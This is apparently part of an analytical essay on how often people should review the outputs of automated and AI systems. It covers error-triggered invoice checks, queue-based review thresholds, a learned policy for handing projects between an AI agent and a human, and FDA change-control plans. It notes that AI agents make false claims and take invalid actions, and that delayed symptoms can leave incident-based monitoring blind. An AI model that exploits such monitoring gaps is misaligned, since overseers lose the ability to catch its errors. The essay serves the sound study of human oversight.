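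Suppose reviewers find four errors on Monday, nothing unusual happens that week, and the firm drops to 80 invoice checks a day. Three weeks later, the supplier changes its servers without telling anyone, and the error rate rises to 4%. With the lower threshold from the earlier example, the CUSUM signals after about 163 checks, or two days. The firm checks 300 more invoices, finds 11 errors, and goes on checking every invoice until the supplier fixes the problem.

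Each rule would miss something on its own.

| Rule | What the firm must know | What the rule would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | Which kinds of work have different error rates | A change within one kind of work |
| Full check after an update | When the update happened | Unannounced changes, and faults that appear only in rare conditions |
| Tapering | How long new kinds of invoice take to arrive | Anything that changes after the taper ends |
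| Random minimum | Roughly how often the error rate changes | Short faults, since reviewers see only about 10 of the 125 invoices in an hour |
| Extra checks after a signal | The smallest rise worth catching | Everything, if nobody is making the checks that feed the signal |

The full check is worth its cost only if more than about one update in 14 raises the error rate to 4%. Compared with checking 8% from the start, it saves about 1,800 on an update that bad and wastes about 140 on a harmless one. A firm whose updates are nearly always harmless should therefore check fewer than 300 invoices. The taper, which is meant to cover invoices that arrive only later in the week, wastes another 280 or so. It's hard to justify if Monday's invoices are typical, because checking the first 300 will already have exposed nearly every bad version.

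The schedule also assumes that the firm has enough reviewers. The team normally makes 180 checks a day, including the reconciliations, but it has to make 540 on the Monday of an update and 1,100 a day after a real decline. If it can make only 200, somebody has to decide which cases go without review.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Wang and Rachev build that decision into their rule. Each case in their model arrives with a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the automated system either decides the case or sends it to a queue for human review. Let a(s, θ) be the expected cost of errors if the system decides, where θ is the current reliability regime. A review costs r. With q cases already waiting or under review, V(q, θ) is the lowest expected future cost. The case should go to a person when

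a(s, θ) ≥ r + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ).

The difference between the two values of V is the harm that adding one more case to the queue does by delaying others. Because a rises with s, the rule is that people review every case that scores above a threshold.

In Wang and Rachev's simulated example, a is 50s² when the system is reliable and 100s² when it is degraded, and a review costs 2. If a place in the queue cost nothing, the threshold for review would be √(2/50) = 0.2 when the system is reliable and √(2/100) = 0.14 when it is degraded. If a place cost 6, the thresholds would be 0.4 and 0.28. A case with a score of 0.3 would therefore get a review on a quiet morning, but on a busy one only if the system was degraded.

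The threshold rises with the queue as long as each additional case costs at least as much as the one before. Wang and Rachev's proof of this is loose because it assumes that taking the lower of two convex (upward-curving) functions at each point gives another convex function. That isn't true in general, because the result can have a peak where the two functions cross. The conclusion is probably still right, because researchers have proved similar results for queues since the 1960s.

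When reliability declines, errors by the automated system do more harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold and review more cases. But more cases will also need review soon, so each place in the queue is worth more, which is a reason to save places for the riskiest cases. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 wouldn't fall if the value of a place rose from 6 to 14 when the system degraded.

To prove that the threshold falls, Wang and Rachev assume that the first effect is at least as large as the second at every risk score and queue length. Their example probably breaks that assumption. At a risk score of zero, errors cause no loss in either regime, so the assumption would hold only if the value of a place in the queue didn't rise at all. The threshold still fell in their simulation, which suggests that the assumption is stricter than necessary.

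The model's capacity limit applies to the average workload across regimes. A safety standard sets the highest threshold allowed in each regime, and therefore the share of cases that people must review. Suppose that share is 10% in the good regime and 60% in the bad one, and the bad regime occurs 20% of the time. With 1,000 cases a day, people must review an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200 cases a day, which is within the limit for a team that can review 220. If the bad regime occurs 30% of the time, the average rises to 250, and the firm must hire reviewers, turn cases away or give up the standard.

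Reviews can still be slow when the team stays within this limit. If the bad regime lasts ten days, a team that can review 220 cases a day falls behind by 380 cases a day and ends with a backlog of 3,800. The last case to arrive waits about 17 days, and the team needs a month of good conditions to clear the backlog.

Wang and Rachev tested the rule in a simulation of content moderation, with ten posts arriving per minute and five reviewers. They compared the rule with a single fixed threshold and with a threshold that responds to the queue but not to the regime.

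| Threshold | Average cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and the regime | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Taken at face value, adaptation cuts the cost by 55%, nearly all of it from watching the queue. But the fixed threshold seems to have been a bad choice. An average queue of 0.22, which includes posts under review, implies that only about one post in 40 went to a reviewer. By the standard formulas for queues, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would send reviewers about 4.2 posts a minute, which is within their capacity. Errors would then cost about 12.5 per minute, reviews 8.4 and delays 2.2, for a total of about 23. This is lower than the 26.05 reported for the supposedly optimal policy. Unless Wang and Rachev measured cost in some way they don't describe, at least one of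 their figures is wrong, and the simulation can't tell us how much an adaptive threshold saves. (They also give the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 each can handle only 6.)

The model's most demanding assumption is that the manager always sees the current regime. It also assumes that she knows how often the system switches between regimes and that these switching rates never change. The model is therefore one of the larger stationary models described earlier, in which the checking rate varies under a fixed policy. In the simulation, a bad spell lasts five minutes on average, during which the reviewers can handle about 30 posts. If the manager had to infer the regime from their findings, most bad spells would end long before she had enough evidence. Wang and Rachev suggest using alarms based on changes in the system's inputs, but Cao's income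 tests showed that such alarms can miss a rise in the error rate.

### Letting recent incidents decide

Yan and colleagues propose a policy based on the fact that an AI agent's errors tend to cluster. In their model, a project is always in one of two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with the AI's help and chooses how much effort to put into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1. In AI mode, the agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard, fixed at 0.01 on the same scale. The supervisor also chooses how urgently to switch modes by setting a rate ν, and the average wait for a handover is 1/ν. The model leaves out immediate overrides, which a critical incident might need.

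The policy's memory has 20 counters for each of two kinds of incident, false claims and invalid actions. An incident adds one to every counter of its kind, and the counters then fade at different speeds, so together they record both the last few moments and a longer history. Yan and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, over 15.7 million simulated steps. The policy's score rises with the quality of the project and falls with human work, checking, handovers and swings in quality.

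In the simulator, checking reduces the chance that one incident triggers another but does not change the baseline rate of incidents. The table shows average scores over 4,096 simulated projects for each starting mode. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | Starting in AI mode | Starting in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.26 | −94.23 |
| Learned policy with incident memory | −93.61 | −94.68 |
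| The same method without the memory | −94.95 | −97.22 |
| AI mode throughout | −98.13 | not applicable |
| Human mode throughout | not applicable | −96.03 |

The learned policy closed 93% of the gap between staying in AI mode and the approximate optimum, and 75% of the corresponding gap for human mode. It tended to bring the human back sooner after incidents in AI mode, and during quiet periods in human mode it reduced checking and returned control to the AI.

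Adapting didn't help by itself. Yan and colleagues trained eight policies using different learning methods, with and without incident memory. When starting in human mode, only the policy in the table that had incident memory did better than staying in that mode. One of the others came close, and the worst two scored below −101. The published intervals cover chance variation between simulated projects but not between training runs, so a second training run of the best method might also do worse.

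The human-mode policy in the table also adjusts its checking effort from moment to moment, using full information about the simulator. The experiment therefore tests when to change who is in charge of a project, and doesn't directly compare adaptive checking with checking at a constant rate.

The supervisor in the simulator also sees every incident as soon as it happens, even when the AI works almost unchecked. The pump's operator and the invoice firm lack this advantage, because they learn about faults by checking. In the failed runs described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the visible symptom typically came long after the original fault. During that time, a supervisor who relied on incident memory would see a clean record and might hand over more control. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let incidents accumulate before a human takes over, and leave the problem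 for later work.

The best policy also depends heavily on numbers that a real supervisor would have to estimate. Yan and colleagues retrained it for different conditions. When the system started in AI mode, the human was in charge 46% of the time under the original settings. This share fell to 1% when they halved the strength with which one incident triggers others, and rose to 74% when they increased that strength by half. It rose to 76% when human work cost 25% less, and fell to 14% when it cost 25% more. A supervisor who used the wrong settings could therefore end up with a very different division of work, though these figures don't show how much she would lose. For the pump, a firm that misjudges λ by a factor of two gets a checking interval that is wrong by a factor of about 1.4, but loses only 6%. The AgentLogs test sessions provide very little data for estimating how strongly incidents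 trigger each other, because they contained only 23 incidents that followed an earlier one.

### Reasons to keep a fixed rate

A rule that responds to recent results will sometimes respond to chance. Suppose a manager normally checks 50 outputs a day, but checks everything the day after reviewers find two or more errors. At a constant error rate of 1%, about one normal day in 11 will lead to a full check even though the error rate hasn't changed. If the rate rises to 4%, about 40% of normal days will still be followed by another day of checking only 50 outputs. CUSUM reduces this problem but responds after a delay. Responding to recent results also made little difference in the supercomputer logs, where re-estimating the failure rate after every failure did about as well as using one long-run average.

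Adaptive rules can also be too demanding for the people who carry them out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents are already overloaded. They have to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and anticipate what could go wrong. They also get approval requests so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. This position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't test checking schedules. Still, supervisors who are this overloaded are unlikely to recalculate their checking rate every day.

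A reviewer may not have to set the checking rate herself. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or others monitor results across many cases and change the system or how people work with it. The reviewer would then only need to handle the next invoice in her queue, while someone with access to the combined results decided what share to check. Wang and Rachev's thresholds suit this arrangement because software can look up the right one in a table for each queue length and regime.

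Moving the calculation into software saves the reviewer work but makes the rule harder to audit. For the invoice schedule, an inspector can use a log of version numbers, check counts and errors to recompute whether the firm should have been checking 8% or 100%. The policy of Yan and colleagues is a neural network with 46 inputs. An inspector could confirm that the firm had followed the network's output, but would find it much harder to explain why the network had reduced checking on a particular afternoon. Gaube and colleagues assign regulatory and contractual duties to a third kind of oversight, done by compliance staff, who would need a rule they can verify.

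Demand for reviews is also highest when reviewers are least able to meet it. Wang and Rachev's threshold lets more medium-risk cases through without review as the queue grows, but they assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. They suggest that later work should let reviewers become slower or less accurate as the backlog grows. If accuracy falls far enough, a large increase in checking could catch few more errors.

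Neither Wang and Rachev nor Yan and colleagues had people work under their rules, so their simulations can't show whether reviewers would follow a changing schedule or how well they would check when the required rate suddenly rose. A fixed rate at least lets a manager plan staffing. For most firms, I would start with a fixed minimum rate of random checks and add a few triggers for extra checks that an inspector can verify, such as a new version number.

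### Re-evaluation tied to updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices in which updates trigger new tests. A manufacturer may want to retrain the model in an AI device many times, and a full application for every change would be slow. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each.

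The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. It recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects.

In the 2024 issue of the same guidance, FDA divides the second part, the modification protocol, into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA also asks for continued safety and effectiveness "across the intended use populations". This matters because a new version can improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

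Such a plan resembles the full check of the first 300 invoices, except that the manufacturer does the testing and agrees on the method with the regulator in advance. Agreeing in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. But the testing still happens only when the device is updated. Around the time Covid-19 arrived, the share of patients who triggered alerts from Epic's sepsis model more than doubled across 24 hospitals, although nobody had updated the model. A hospital therefore needs to check a device's results between updates, including when the hospital's mix of patients changes.

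The guidance is also not binding. Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers weren't using the plans the guidance describes, according to the regulatory news service RAPS.

Generative AI makes the trigger less certain. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that a device may rely on another company's language model, which that company may update after the device goes on sale. The device maker can't schedule a test for an update it doesn't know about. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, with comments open until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper raises the possibility that manufacturers might need to monitor the underlying model as well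 as their own. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no requirements, so it doesn't yet commit anyone to a minimum number of checks between updates.
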